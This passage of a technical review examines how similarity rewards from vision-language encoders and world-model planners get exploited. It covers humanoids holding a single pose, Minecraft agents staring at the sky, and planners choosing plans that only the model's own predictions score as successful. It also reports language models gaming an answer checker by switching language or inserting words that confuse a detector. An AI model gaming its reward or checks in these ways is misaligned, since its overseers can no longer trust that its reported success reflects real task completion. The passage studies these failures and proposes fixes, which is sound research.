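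In a separate set of tasks, such as conducting an orchestra, Cui and colleagues tested the components one at a time. Task completion was 6.1 with CLIP scores of simulator pictures, 6.8 with the predicted embeddings, and 7.9 with the predicted embeddings and the code together. More realistic pictures helped, but the code added more. In all these tests, a controller already trained on human movement carried out the actions, which probably prevented many odd poses that a humanoid learning from scratch could have found.

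### Poses that look right from one side

Rocamonde and colleagues scored the humanoid using images from a single camera. Even in realistic images, different poses can look nearly the same from one direction.

Cachet and colleagues showed how an optimizer can run into this problem. They first found the pose whose picture scored highest for a description, then had a separately trained policy move the humanoid into it. This lets a person inspect the chosen pose before the policy is used. For each of 256 descriptions, they searched 2.5 million poses of a humanoid with a cube, using a large CLIP-type encoder to score a front-view picture of each pose.

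Some of the best-scoring poses looked right in that picture and wrong in others. For "holding a blue box", the humanoid and the cube appeared to be together, but from the side they were far apart. For "downward-facing dog yoga pose", one leg was hidden behind the body. For "boxing guard", the humanoid was in a position it could not have held without falling. The search found these false matches by taking the highest score.

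The average scores show the same effect. Poses chosen by their score from the front averaged 0.626 from that view but only 0.584 from 45 degrees to the left. When Cachet and colleagues chose poses by their average score from three directions, the figures were 0.615 and 0.610. The extra views lowered the front score only slightly and made the result depend much less on the camera angle.

Using a different encoder would not have exposed the problem. When four encoders that had no part in the search scored the poses from the front, they also gave a higher average score to those chosen using only the front view than to those chosen using three views. From the left, all four scored the three-view poses higher. The problem therefore comes mainly from relying on a single picture, which doesn't show the whole pose, and less from any one encoder's mistakes. A person judging the humanoid from the same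 camera could be misled too.

Cachet and colleagues illustrate six such cases but do not count how many of the 256 descriptions produced one. Their search could also place the humanoid in any pose, whereas a trained policy has to reach its pose and keep it. The unstable boxing guard would earn a policy little reward, because the humanoid would soon fall out of it. A policy would not have this problem with the cube standing some distance away.

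### Holding one pose instead of running

One picture can show that a humanoid is kneeling, but running is a sequence of poses. *MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the reward is the similarity between each picture and a sentence about running, the humanoid maximizes its reward by repeatedly returning to the pose that best matches "running", without alternating its legs.

When the reward adds up scores for individual pictures, a humanoid that holds the best-scoring pose of a stride will score at least as well as one that runs, if its body can hold that pose. Suppose the poses in a full stride have cosine similarities between 0.24 and 0.30 with the sentence, averaging 0.27. A humanoid that runs averages 0.27 per step, and one that holds the best pose gets 0.30. The same is true of any stride, because an average can't exceed the highest value in it.

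A better image encoder would not remove this incentive, because a picture of a runner in mid-stride does match the word "running" and is correctly given a high score. The error is in using the score of a picture to score a movement. *Text-Aware Diffusion for Policy Learning* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about speed and, in some cases, direction, which can't be judged from separate images. Only physics prevents a humanoid from freezing in the pose, since it can't hover in the middle of a stride.

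The remedy in *MVR* is to score videos from several cameras. It works as follows.

1. The program renders every ninth episode as a video from one of four cameras placed around the humanoid, changing cameras as training goes on.
2. ViCLIP, an encoder trained on captioned videos, scores segments of 64 frames against the sentence.
3. A small network learns to rate the simulator's states so that its average rating for a segment predicts which of two videos ViCLIP prefers. A second training term makes segments similar in the network when their videos are similar in ViCLIP, which reduces the influence of the camera.
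4. The program keeps the ten sequences with the highest video scores so far as a reference.
5. The policy receives a reward that combines the benchmark's own reward with a comparison to the reference.

If f(s) is the network's rating of state s, the combined reward is

r(s) = r_task(s) + w × average of log σ( f(s) − f(s′) )

where s′ runs over the reference states, σ is the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and w is a weight. The task reward pays for measurable progress, such as moving forward at the required speed.

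Luo, Zhang and colleagues say the second term fades to zero once the humanoid moves like the reference. But by the formula, a state rated the same as the reference gets log ½, about −0.69. If every state the humanoid visits has about that rating, the term is nearly constant, and differences in reward between states come mainly from the task reward. In one sitting task, the term's size late in successful episodes fell to 23% of its value early in training.

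The table shows average returns on nine of the 27 simulated humanoid tasks in HumanoidBench. Each of the nine has a maximum return of 1,000. All three methods use the TQC learning algorithm.

| Task | Task reward only (TQC) | With CLIP image similarity | With MVR | Threshold for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 511 | 535 | 927 | 700 |
| Run | 648 | 15 | 749 | 700 |
| Stairs | 283 | 45 | 209 | 700 |
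| Slopes | 515 | 163 | 735 | 700 |
| Stand | 577 | 729 | 919 | 800 |
| Sit, chair close behind | 822 | 294 | 861 | 750 |
| Sit, movable chair | 512 | 323 | 757 | 750 |
| Balance on a board | 257 | 654 | 300 | 800 |
| Balance, moving pivot | 92 | 107 | 96 | 800 |

Adding CLIP's image similarity reduced the return for running to almost nothing, even though the humanoid could still earn the task reward for speed. This would fit with the humanoid settling on a pose, but we can't tell from a return of 15 whether it froze, fell or did something else. Frozen poses also can't explain the whole table, because image similarity didn't harm walking on average but did a lot of harm to sitting, which is a pose the humanoid should hold.

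The comparison is also somewhat unfair to CLIP. Luo, Zhang and colleagues used ViT-H-14, a version with which Rocamonde and colleagues failed to teach kneeling, and trained a network to imitate its scores instead of computing them at every step. A fairer test changed MVR only by replacing the videos with single images scored by CLIP. This also lowered performance, so at least part of MVR's benefit comes from using video.

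With MVR, average returns passed the threshold on six tasks, compared with one for the task reward alone. The results come from three seeds and vary widely on some tasks. Going from one camera to four seemed to help, raising the return by 96 to 98 points on running, slopes and sitting on the movable chair. But the best single camera for running, at 180 degrees, gave a return of 875, compared with 749 for the mixture. Using several cameras is mainly useful when nobody knows in advance which one is best. On ten tasks with a robot arm, MVR raised the average success rate from 44% to 54%, again with large differences between seeds.

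With video similarity as its only reward, MVR had returns below 10 on all four tasks that Luo, Zhang and colleagues tested, including standing. The video score seems to guide the style of movement, while a reward computed from the simulator's state ensures that the humanoid moves. That second reward is the kind of hand-written measure that a text description was supposed to replace. Video encoders can have blind spots too. CLIP-based video rewards, for example, gave high scores to reversed recordings.

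### Whether larger encoders make the reward robust

Rocamonde and colleagues expect larger models to overcome most of the limitations they found, and in their abstract they call CLIP rewards "remarkably robust as long as the VLM [vision-language model] is large enough". Their evidence is the kneeling task, which they repeated with four versions of CLIP. The success rate was 0% with RN50, ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14, and 100% with the largest, ViT-bigG-14.

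They also measured how well each version's scores agreed with a person's labels for the same images, kneeling or not kneeling. They used the EPIC distance, which for this task is

D = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

where ρ is the correlation between score and label. The distance is 0 for perfect agreement and about 0.71 if score and label are unrelated. It shrank steadily as the encoders grew, without a jump that would have predicted the sudden success of the largest.

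A smooth improvement in scores can produce a sudden change in behaviour if a false match is involved. In the earlier example of KL-penalized training, where real successes scored 0.80, lowering a false match from 0.85 to 0.70 raised the success rate under strong optimization from 8% to 99%. Soft Actor-Critic maximizes a different objective, but it also favours the behaviour that scores best. Perhaps some other pose scored slightly higher than kneeling with ViT-H-14 and slightly lower with ViT-bigG-14. The smaller encoders' scores may instead have been too noisy to learn from.

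The blog post accompanying the paper gives some support to the first explanation. It reports that preliminary experiments with smaller CLIP models produced behaviour that looked like reward hacking, which disappeared entirely with larger models. The post doesn't describe the behaviour, though. To confirm that it was reward hacking, one would need to train an agent with a small encoder, then use that encoder to score both the agent's final poses and real kneeling.

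The EPIC distances can't settle this, because the labelled images all came from a humanoid trained with the largest encoder. If a smaller encoder had led its humanoid to some other pose, that pose might not appear in the images. The distance also depends on the average scores of kneeling and non-kneeling images, which a few high-scoring false matches would hardly change.

A larger encoder probably helped a great deal with kneeling. The evidence that larger encoders help in general is weaker, because it comes from one pose and two seeds per encoder, and the four encoders differ in architecture and training data as well as size. Luo, Zhang and colleagues found a less regular pattern with two sizes of ViCLIP. The larger version gave clearly better average returns on running and on sitting on the movable chair, made no difference to standing and did slightly worse on slopes. In the sitting task,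 its raw scores also correlated less with the task reward (0.21, compared with 0.51 for the smaller version), although both tracked actual success about equally well (0.91 and 0.90).

A larger encoder also can't recover information that the picture lacks. A search with a very large encoder produced the poses that looked right only from the front, and an image encoder of any size would reward the frozen running pose. Newer models may have other biases. *PhySA* (2026) reports that four production vision-language models gave higher aesthetic scores to jerkier motion.

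A score is robust to optimization if success stays high as the optimizer searches longer or more effectively, so a high success rate after one amount of training doesn't test robustness. Rocamonde and colleagues left this test to future work in the paper, and in their post they call it the first major open question. They could have run a first version with their saved policies, by labelling episodes from all 300 or so policies for a pose and plotting success against CLIP reward. The plot would show whether success kept rising up to the highest rewards or began to fall before them.

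## Agents trained on similarity rewards in games and simulated tasks

Most tasks, unlike kneeling, need several steps in a certain order, and an agent can earn similarity rewards along the way without finishing. Many of the agents in this section also received a true reward for finishing, which could correct their mistakes.

### Following a walkthrough in three games

Huang and colleagues gave their agents written walkthroughs, such as 97 instructions for Montezuma's Revenge ("jump over the skull", "jump to grab the key"). The training program worked through them in order:

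1. After each action, an encoder compared the agent's recent behaviour with the current instruction. The agent received the cosine similarity as a reward, on top of any reward from the game.
2. The program added up the similarity rewards for that instruction.
3. When the total reached 2.0, the program moved on to the next instruction.

This loop did not check whether the agent had carried out the instruction. If each step scored a cosine similarity of 0.4, the agent could move on after five steps of the wrong behaviour.

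The study adapted two earlier reward models, Pixl2R, which scores only the latest frame, and ELLM-, which scores a short sequence of frames. The video encoder X-CLIP was much less precise than CLIP on two of the games. In Crafter, only 21% of the recording-instruction pairs that X-CLIP accepted were real matches, so the later experiments used CLIP.

The comparison was with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and with PPO plus DEIR, a reward for exploration that ignores the instructions. If s_k is the success rate on subtask k out of N, the score is

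exp( (1/N) Σ ln(1 + s_k) ) − 1

This favours an agent that succeeds at many subtasks over one that repeats a few.

| Reward added to PPO | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration (DEIR) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity, one frame (Pixl2R) | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity, several frames (ELLM-) | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
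| ELLM- and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

In all three games, agents with similarity rewards scored lower than agents with no added reward. In Minigrid, similarity rewards also undid much of the benefit of exploration, cutting the score from 55.5 to 17.3 or 30.9.

Some of the three games are better evidence than others that errors in the reward caused this. In Montezuma's Revenge, the differences are small, and no agent got far because training lasted 8 million frames and mastering the game takes about a billion. In Crafter, the walkthrough gave a fixed route to a diamond but no advice for handling zombie attacks, so even a perfect reward for following it might have lowered the score.

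The damage was greatest in Minigrid, but the reward there made both kinds of error. It often came before the agent reached the goal, and it also missed many real successes, probably because the game's abstract shapes look nothing like the pictures in CLIP's training data.

### Where the agents collected their rewards

Huang and colleagues mapped where agents in Montezuma's Revenge received similarity rewards. The goal was to grab a key and leave the room, but agents received rewards across large areas of the room, including for the easy movements mentioned earlier and even for falling off cliffs.

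The reward models had looked accurate before they were used to train agents. They had learned from pairs of expert recordings and instructions, about 80,000 each for Minigrid and Crafter and about 300 for Montezuma's Revenge. In Crafter, the ELLM- model had a precision of 98% on test recordings, so only 2% of the pairs it accepted were false. Huang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the difference between these recordings and what a learning agent does. This is plausible, since experts seldom make a learner's mistakes, such as falling off cliffs.

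The 98% precision may be too high, however. With the reported recall of 97%, it would give an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of about 0.98, but the paper lists 0.85, which would correspond to a precision of 76%. The figures may be averaged differently, but the discrepancy leaves some doubt about how accurate the reward was to begin with.

### Adding false rewards and deleting true ones

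To compare missing rewards with false ones directly, Huang and colleagues replaced the encoder with rewards computed from the game's internal data. One version deleted a percentage of the rewards for reaching subgoals. Another kept them all and added a one-off reward of 0.1 at locations covering a percentage of the map. The agents did worse with the false rewards than with the missing ones.

The same percentage produces different numbers of errors in the two versions, though. If a map has 1,000 locations and 10 subgoals, 10% means 100 false rewards in one version and one missing reward in the other. The experiment shows that small, scattered false rewards can do more damage than occasional missing rewards, but not that one false reward does more harm than one missing reward.

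A second experiment used three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent had to leave through a particular door. Here the exploration reward was random network distillation (RND), which rewards unfamiliar observations. The learning score in the table is the area under the curve of total reward during training, so agents that learn sooner score higher.

| Reward added to PPO | Learning score | Reached the goal |
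|---|---|---|
| None | All failed | 0% |
| Exploration (RND) | 0.550 | 100% |
| Perfect instruction reward | 0.287 | 100% |
| RND and perfect instruction reward | 0.608 | 100% |
| RND and a reward that also pays near each target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| RND and a reward that ignores the order of instructions | 0.051 | 16.7% |

Agents could collect a small reward for being near a target even while falling past it, so they visited dead ends such as cliffs more often. Ignoring the order of the instructions did much more damage. Agents kept following the last instruction, to walk left toward the exit, without first getting the key that opens it.

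Huang and colleagues treat RND alone as the extreme case of false negatives, because the agent receives no instruction rewards. Under that interpretation, removing every true reward lowered the learning score only from 0.608 to 0.550, whereas adding false rewards lowered it to 0.183 or 0.051.

But the comparison depends on RND. Missing rewards did little harm to agents with RND, because they had another way of finding the goal. Without RND, deleting the instruction rewards cut the success rate from 100% to zero. RND alone even beat the perfect instruction reward alone, because the exploring agents found a shortcut that the walkthrough lacked, jumping straight to a rope.

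These tasks may also exaggerate the harm because true rewards are extremely sparse, which leaves the agent little feedback to counter false ones.

Newer experiments with language models also suggest that the outcome depends on what other rewarded answers the learner can find. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), an automatic checker rejected every answer written in English, even correct ones. Training started slowly but recovered because the models found answers the checker would accept. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. The paper notes that if a checker rejected everything from some domain, the model would have nothing to learn from in that domain.

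*Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?* (2026) reports that correcting false successes in a simulated world raised performance from 45.0% to 60.5%, while correcting false failures raised it to 52.5%. False successes were also 2.9 to 10.9 times as common, so the larger gain doesn't show that each one did more harm. In ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, false failures were more common.

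### A yes-or-no reward that ends the episode

Baumli and colleagues at DeepMind got much better results from CLIP in two simulators, without fine-tuning it and without training their agents on the ground-truth reward. In Playhouse, the agent moves through a home and must find an object, lift it or place it near another. In AndroidEnv, it operates an emulated phone and must open a named app. As the agents collected more CLIP reward, the ground-truth reward rose too.

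Several features of the design help explain why these results differ from those of Huang and colleagues. The reward is 1 or 0, depending on the threshold described earlier, and a 1 ends the episode. An agent therefore can't accumulate small rewards for partial matches, or move on to a later instruction while leaving an earlier one undone.

Comparing the target sentence with other goals also helps. A picture of a tidy room may raise the cosine similarity for every sentence about household objects, but it won't raise the target's probability relative to the others. This protects against confusion between goals on the list, but less so against a false match that resembles the target and none of the alternatives.

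The tasks also suit the encoder because a single image can often show success, such as a screenshot of an open app. In the AndroidEnv experiments, sentence templates that described the outcome, such as "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android", worked better than instructions such as "Open [TASK]". Increasing the encoder's size from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters made the reward more accurate on recorded episodes and led to better agents.

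The remaining gap between CLIP reward and true reward is hard to interpret because the plots compare CLIP reward during training with true reward on held-out goals. Some of the gap may therefore come from agents that had not learned to handle new goals, rather than from false matches.

With a yes-or-no reward, however, a false match that passes the threshold earns as much as a real success. If future rewards count for less, the agent will prefer whichever is quicker to reach. The good results suggest that few easy false matches passed the threshold in these tasks, so the design might still fail where such matches are common.

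Setting a high threshold still seems to help newer models. *VLAW* (2026) uses a language model to judge from video whether a robot's attempts succeeded. The model's plain yes-or-no answers too often counted failures as successes. Accepting only attempts for which it gave "yes" a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced these false positives on 40 attempts that people had labelled. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), however, an agent trained on a similar model's yes-or-no rewards in a simulated nut-assembly task collected high rewards without ever completing the assembly.

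### Robot arms that approach without touching

*FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied ten tasks from Meta-world, a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The true reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise. It added a similarity reward of 0.05 times the cosine between the embeddings of the camera image and a sentence describing the task, using either CLIP or LIV, an encoder designed for robotics.

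When the robot arm had to close a window by pushing its handle, it moved close to the window but never touched the handle. When it had to open a door, it moved straight to where the gripper would be after opening the door, again without touching the handle. This could be a false match, since the arm was where it would be in the finished scene and only the door was wrong. But Fu and colleagues do not compare the scores of an open and a closed door with the arm in that position, so the arm may instead have followed an erratic score until it got stuck.

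With the similarity reward alone, the arm failed at all ten tasks, including closing a drawer, which it learned in every run from the true reward. The table shows success rates, averaged over five runs per task, when the arm received both rewards.

| Task | True reward only | With LIV | With CLIP | With LIV, taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reach a point | 60% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
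| Open a window | 80% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Close a window | 60% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Open a door | 50% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Open a drawer | 20% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Press a button from above | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Average of all ten | 37% | 28% | 38% | 54% |

None of these methods solved the other three tasks, which involved inserting a peg, pushing an object, and picking one up and placing it. The averages are only weak evidence that similarity rewards do harm, because the drop from 37% to 28% with LIV amounts to four or five of 50 training runs, and CLIP made no difference on average. The effect also depended on the encoder, since the arm never learned to open the door with LIV but did about as well with CLIP as with the true reward alone.

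The last column shows results after Fu and colleagues added a second agent trained only on the true reward. The two agents took turns controlling the arm within each episode until they had collected enough successful examples. The average success rate rose from 28% to 54% with the same similarity reward. So a large part of the problem was that the first agent had stopped exploring, and it could learn the task once something moved the arm away from where it was stuck. It is less clear whether the similarity reward helped, because the comparison does not include two agents taking turns without it.

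Fu and colleagues' full method also adjusts the embeddings during training, and it reached an average of 76%.

### Keeping the target in view in Minecraft

In Minecraft, an agent often has to find an animal, approach it and do something to it. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MineDojo*, fine-tuned CLIP for this game on 640,000 clips from narrated YouTube videos. The resulting model, MineCLIP, compares the agent's last 16 frames with the instruction and with a list of other instructions. If P is the probability it gives the right one out of N, the reward is

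r = max( P − 1/N, 0 )

so a match no better than chance earns nothing.

Fan and colleagues added a bonus for success on eight tasks where the simulator could check it. The average success rate was 37% with MineCLIP, 45% with hand-written rewards, 7% with the bonus alone, and zero with ordinary CLIP. Since even the bonus alone did better than ordinary CLIP, they suspect that ordinary CLIP misled the agents, perhaps because Minecraft's animals look so unlike real ones.

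A version of MineCLIP that averaged the frames, ignoring their order, reached only 17%. It succeeded more often than the main version at fighting zombies (72% compared with 47%) but never at hunting a cow, where the main version reached 84%. The results varied widely between runs on many tasks, but they agree with Huang and colleagues' finding that a reward that ignores order can fail badly on some tasks.

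Four other tasks, such as digging a hole, had no automatic test of success. Fan and colleagues used MineCLIP itself to judge them, even for agents trained to maximize MineCLIP's reward, so an agent that had learned to fool the model would have counted as successful. They checked MineCLIP on 100 successful and 100 failed recordings per task, and it matched human judgements almost perfectly. But on the task of finding an ocean, ordinary CLIP also matched human judgements almost perfectly (an F1 score of 98%), and agents trained on it succeeded only 10% of the time.

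*Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (Jiang, Yue and colleagues, 2023) found that MineCLIP gave similarly high rewards whenever the target was in view, whether or not the agent was getting closer. This matters most in hunting, because an animal runs away when hit and the agent has to chase it.

Their replacement, CLIP4MC, uses the target's size on the screen as a stand-in for how close the agent is. During training, they sometimes swapped a clip that matched its caption with one that did not, and did so more often when the target was small. If A is the share of the image that the target fills, the probability of a swap is

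0.5 × max( 0, 1 − A/0.02 )

A clip is swapped almost half the time if the cow in it is barely visible, and never if the cow fills 2% or more of the image. The model therefore learns to give distant targets lower scores. The table compares this model with the original MineCLIP and with a version retrained on cleaner data. All the agents also received a reward of 100 for completing the task.

| Task | MineCLIP | MineCLIP, cleaner data | CLIP4MC |
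|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 84% | 84% | 85% |
| Shear a sheep | 73% | 72% | 75% |
| Fight a spider | 83% | 75% | 86% |
| Fight a zombie | 57% | 64% | 70% |
| Hunt a cow | 12% | 17% | 40% |
| Hunt a sheep | 29% | 33% | 46% |
| Hunt a pig | 2% | 14% | 31% |
| Hunt a chicken | 0% | 15% | 26% |

The gains are largest where the agent has to keep moving closer to its target, which supports Jiang and colleagues' explanation. But MineCLIP's reward also partly tracked the target's size on the screen. Over 5,000 steps of hunting a cow, the correlation was 0.62, compared with 0.81 for CLIP4MC. Size is an imperfect measure of progress, because an agent might learn to keep a cow large in view without hitting it.

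The agents trained to hunt chickens with the original MineCLIP tended to keep looking at the sky. Jiang and colleagues infer from this behaviour that looking at the sky earned a high reward, but they do not report its score. They blame training clips whose narration did not match the picture. The agents never caught a chicken, so the reward of 100 for success could not correct the behaviour.

The learning method also matters. Trained with the original MineCLIP, Fan and colleagues' agents succeeded at hunting cows in 84% of episodes, but Jiang and colleagues' agents succeeded in only 12%. One difference is that Fan and colleagues' agents also imitated their own highest-scoring episodes, which may have helped them learn more from rare successes.

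*RL-GPT* (2024) pairs the MineCLIP reward with a second reward based on the agent's distance to the target, which it takes from the simulator rather than inferring from similarity. In fights, the agent earns this second reward only when it gets closer than it has been before, so it can't collect the reward repeatedly by stepping back and forth.

### Getting stuck below the best score

For a single pose, the main danger is a false match that scores as high as the goal. Over a longer task, an agent can get stuck at a false match even if it scores lower than the goal. In Montezuma's Revenge, the order-blind reward was still highest for an agent that completed every instruction, yet most agents got stuck near the exit without the key. Comparing the scores of a finished and a failed attempt would not have revealed the problem.

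Discounting can make such a trap the best choice even for an agent that knows about the alternative. In Minigrid and Crafter, Huang and colleagues multiplied the value of future rewards by 0.95 for each step of delay. Suppose an agent can either take a false reward of 0.5 now or spend 40 more steps on a real success worth 1, and either choice ends the episode. The discounted success is worth 0.95⁴⁰, or about 0.13, so the agent should take the false reward. With the factor of 0.99 that they used for Montezuma's Revenge, the success is worth 0.67, so the agent should keep going.

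Testing a reward for a longer task means scoring the whole route as well as the end. Fu and colleagues did this for an expert pressing a button from above, and found that the cosine similarity did not rise steadily as the arm approached the button. A similar test could score the places where agents tend to stop, such as beside the window or facing the sky, and compare each score with those of the next few steps in a successful attempt. If the next steps score lower, the agent has to give up reward before it can make progress.

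## Planners that minimize distance to a goal image

A planner with a world model can exploit errors in the model's predictions as well as errors in the encoder. Replanning can help with prediction errors, because once the robot has moved, the new camera image embeds far from the goal and the planner can try again from there. It doesn't help when the encoder is wrong, because the new image also scores as close to the goal.

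### Longer searches, worse plans

Tian and colleagues ran CEM with its released settings and, after each of its 30 iterations, executed the current plan in the simulator from the original starting state. On the Wall task, with DINO-WM as the world model, the success rate rose to 56% after 11 iterations and fell to 39% after 30. When they extended the search to 60 iterations, the success rate fell to 28%. The predicted cost kept falling throughout the standard 30 iterations.

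CEM found a working plan at some iteration for 122 of the 148 Wall problems, but only 58 of its final plans worked. Stopping early recovers only some of this loss, because the best iteration to stop at differs between problems and no single iteration solved more than 56% of them. The declines were smaller with LeWorldModel, from 68% to 64% on Cube and from 80% to 77% on Two-Room.

Tian and colleagues call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it reaches the goal but its execution does not. The adversarial rate of a planner is

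(problems solved by the plan of some iteration but failed by the final plan) / (problems solved by the plan of some iteration)

which for Wall is 64/122, or 52%. They measured it for thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. These included a third released model, JEPA-WM, and a second planner, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which averages the sampled action sequences with more weight on those of low predicted cost. The rate ranged from 0% to 68%, and seven combinations had a rate of 14% or more.

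The other six had rates of 8% or less, which may not reflect a real decline. A problem counts as solved if any of 30 plans solves it, so a plan that ends near the edge of the tolerance could pass at one iteration and fail at the next.

The model's predictions barely reveal which plans will fail. Tian and colleagues took problems that CEM had solved at some iteration and compared plans from later iterations that still worked with those that failed. For each warning sign, they computed the AUROC, the probability that the sign ranks a randomly chosen failing plan as more suspicious than a randomly chosen working one, where guessing gives 0.5. The predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example did slightly worse than guessing, and the best of several other novelty measures reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube.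 Because the search has already selected plans whose predicted final states look like the goal, those of failing plans look as ordinary as those of working plans.

Limiting the planner to actions within the range of the training data cut the adversarial rate on Wall to 37%. The rate on Cube stayed at 16%, because only 3% of the planned actions there had been outside that range. Most of the bad plans on Cube combined in-range actions into a sequence that the model mispredicts.

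A low average error protects a planner no better than it protected reward models. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) points out that this is because the planner concentrates on action sequences that the error makes look better than they are. Tian and colleagues measured this effect on Wall by executing 50 candidates from a single iteration. At iteration 10, about 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. At iteration 20, only 44% did, so CEM was selecting mostly on model error.

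### A wrong prediction or a false match

The adversarial rate includes failures regardless of cause, so a plan that ended in a false match would count if it displaced a plan that worked.

The cost of the scenes actually reached helps distinguish the causes. On Wall, as described earlier, it rose after the eleventh iteration. On Cube and Two-Room, the median cost also stopped falling or rose, while the predicted cost kept falling. In the typical case, then, the encoder placed the failed scene far from the goal, although the world model had predicted it would be closer. Some individual failures could still be false matches, since medians describe only the typical case.

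Replanning helped most on Wall, where the released procedure stops each search after 10 iterations, before plans deteriorate much. The first plan solved 54% of the problems and the second raised the total to 88%, as one would expect if the new camera image showed the error. On Cube, a second plan raised success only from 64% to 70%. This doesn't prove that the remaining failures were false matches, because the model could have repeated the same misprediction, or a dropped cube may be harder to retrieve.

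*PhyLatent* separates the two errors in individual Cube decisions that went wrong with LeWorldModel. It resets the simulator to the moment of planning, executes both the plan that CEM chose and another candidate from the same search, and encodes both outcomes.

| Decision | Measure | Chosen plan, failed | Alternative, succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Cost of the scene reached | 207 | 345 |
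| Second | Cost of the scene reached | 227 | 81 |
| Second | Cost the model predicted | 2.9 | 55 |

In the first decision, the chosen plan left the cube 10 cm from its goal and the alternative left it 1.5 cm away, but the encoder scored the chosen plan's outcome as closer. This is a false match, and a perfect world model would not have prevented it. In the second decision, the encoder ranked the outcomes correctly, but the world model's predictions reversed the order. The two failed scenes have almost the same score, so identifying the error behind each one required comparing it with a successful outcome.

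A third decision went wrong because the appearance changed. The robot, the cube and the goal were in the same places as before, and restoring the original appearance for only the first planning call was enough for success.

These are selected examples, so they don't show how often each error occurs. *PhyLatent* also reports that LeWorldModel got the order wrong in 45.5% of comparisons between physical states on Cube and 14.5% of comparisons between predicted futures. The two tests choose their comparisons differently, so encoding errors don't necessarily cause three times as many failures as prediction errors. Prediction errors are also common on this task. The ranking agreement that Hu and colleagues report implies that LeWorldModel's predictions put two candidate plans in the same order as their encoded outcomes only about 68% of the time.

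### Mislabelled positions in the Wall data

The Wall failures stem from the mismatch Tian and colleagues found between the images and the stored positions in the training data. For each unit of action, the agent moves two units in the images but only one in the stored positions. Despite this, the model's validation loss was normal.

They corrected the positions and trained the model further. CEM's success rate rose from 39% to 82%, and its adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%. Positions read from the images, without using the simulator, worked about as well (85% and 3%). As a control, they gave the model the same further training with the original positions. It reached 42% on a set of 50 problems, compared with 84% for the corrected version, so the improvement came from correcting the positions rather than from the extra training.

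This is unusually good evidence of a cause, and it means that the two most prominent results, for CEM and MPPI with DINO-WM on Wall, are due in large part to a mistake in one dataset. Tian and colleagues identify no such mistake for LeWorldModel, whose adversarial rates were 16% to 17% on Cube and 47% on Reacher.

### Reading the actions back from the predicted states

Tian and colleagues propose a fix, the round-trip check, that changes how the planner ranks candidates but leaves the world model unchanged. The check relies on comparing the predicted states with the actions in the plan that are supposed to produce them.

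1. A small network learns from recorded data to estimate, from two consecutive embeddings, the sum of the five actions between them.
2. During planning, the world model predicts a series of embeddings for each candidate plan.
3. The network reads a sum of actions from each consecutive pair. The residual r is the average squared difference between these sums and the planned ones.
4. The planner minimizes the predicted cost ĉ plus a penalty:

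ĉ + λr, with λ = β × (spread of ĉ) / (spread of r)

The spreads are standard deviations over the candidates in the current iteration, and Tian and colleagues chose the weight β using separate problems.

The network estimates sums of actions because the individual actions can't be recovered. These models predict one embedding for every five actions, and moving up then right can lead to the same place as moving right then up. On Two-Room, the network explained 96% of the variance in the sums, while a version that estimated individual actions did no better than always guessing their average. Penalizing plans based on individual actions therefore marks down good plans for details that the embeddings don't contain, and it raised success on Wall only to 64%.

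Suppose the model wrongly prefers a bad plan to a good one. The check reverses the choice if

λ (r of the bad plan − r of the good plan) > ĉ of the good plan − ĉ of the bad plan

The check works only if the bad plan's actions fit its predicted states poorly enough for the penalty to outweigh the plan's lower predicted cost. But the encoder can falsely match a state to the goal even when the model has predicted that state correctly. The actions then fit the states, and the penalty is small for both plans. The check should therefore correct rollout errors but not encoder errors.

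The table shows success rates for a single plan without replanning.

| World model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success, planner alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
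| LeWorldModel | Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
| LeWorldModel | Push-T | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel | Two-Room | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel | Two-Room | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

All seven combinations with adversarial rates of 14% or more improved, five of them significantly. Of the other six, none improved significantly and five got worse, with JEPA-WM on Push-T declining the most. If a planner rarely abandons good plans, a penalty can help only a little and can still push the search away from plans that would have worked. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the adversarial rate first and using the check only where it is high.

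Reacher is the exception among the high rates, with a gain of only four percentage points. Its actions are torques on the arm's joints, and their effects don't simply add up over five steps, so the sum of the torques poorly describes what the arm did.

With replanning, the check raised success on Cube from 70% to 81%. It made almost no difference on Wall (88% and 89%), where the early stop and the second plan had already dealt with most failures. Without replanning, an alternative that penalized disagreement among five predictors reached 61% on Wall, better than CEM alone but worse than the check.

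### Matching the arm and leaving the object

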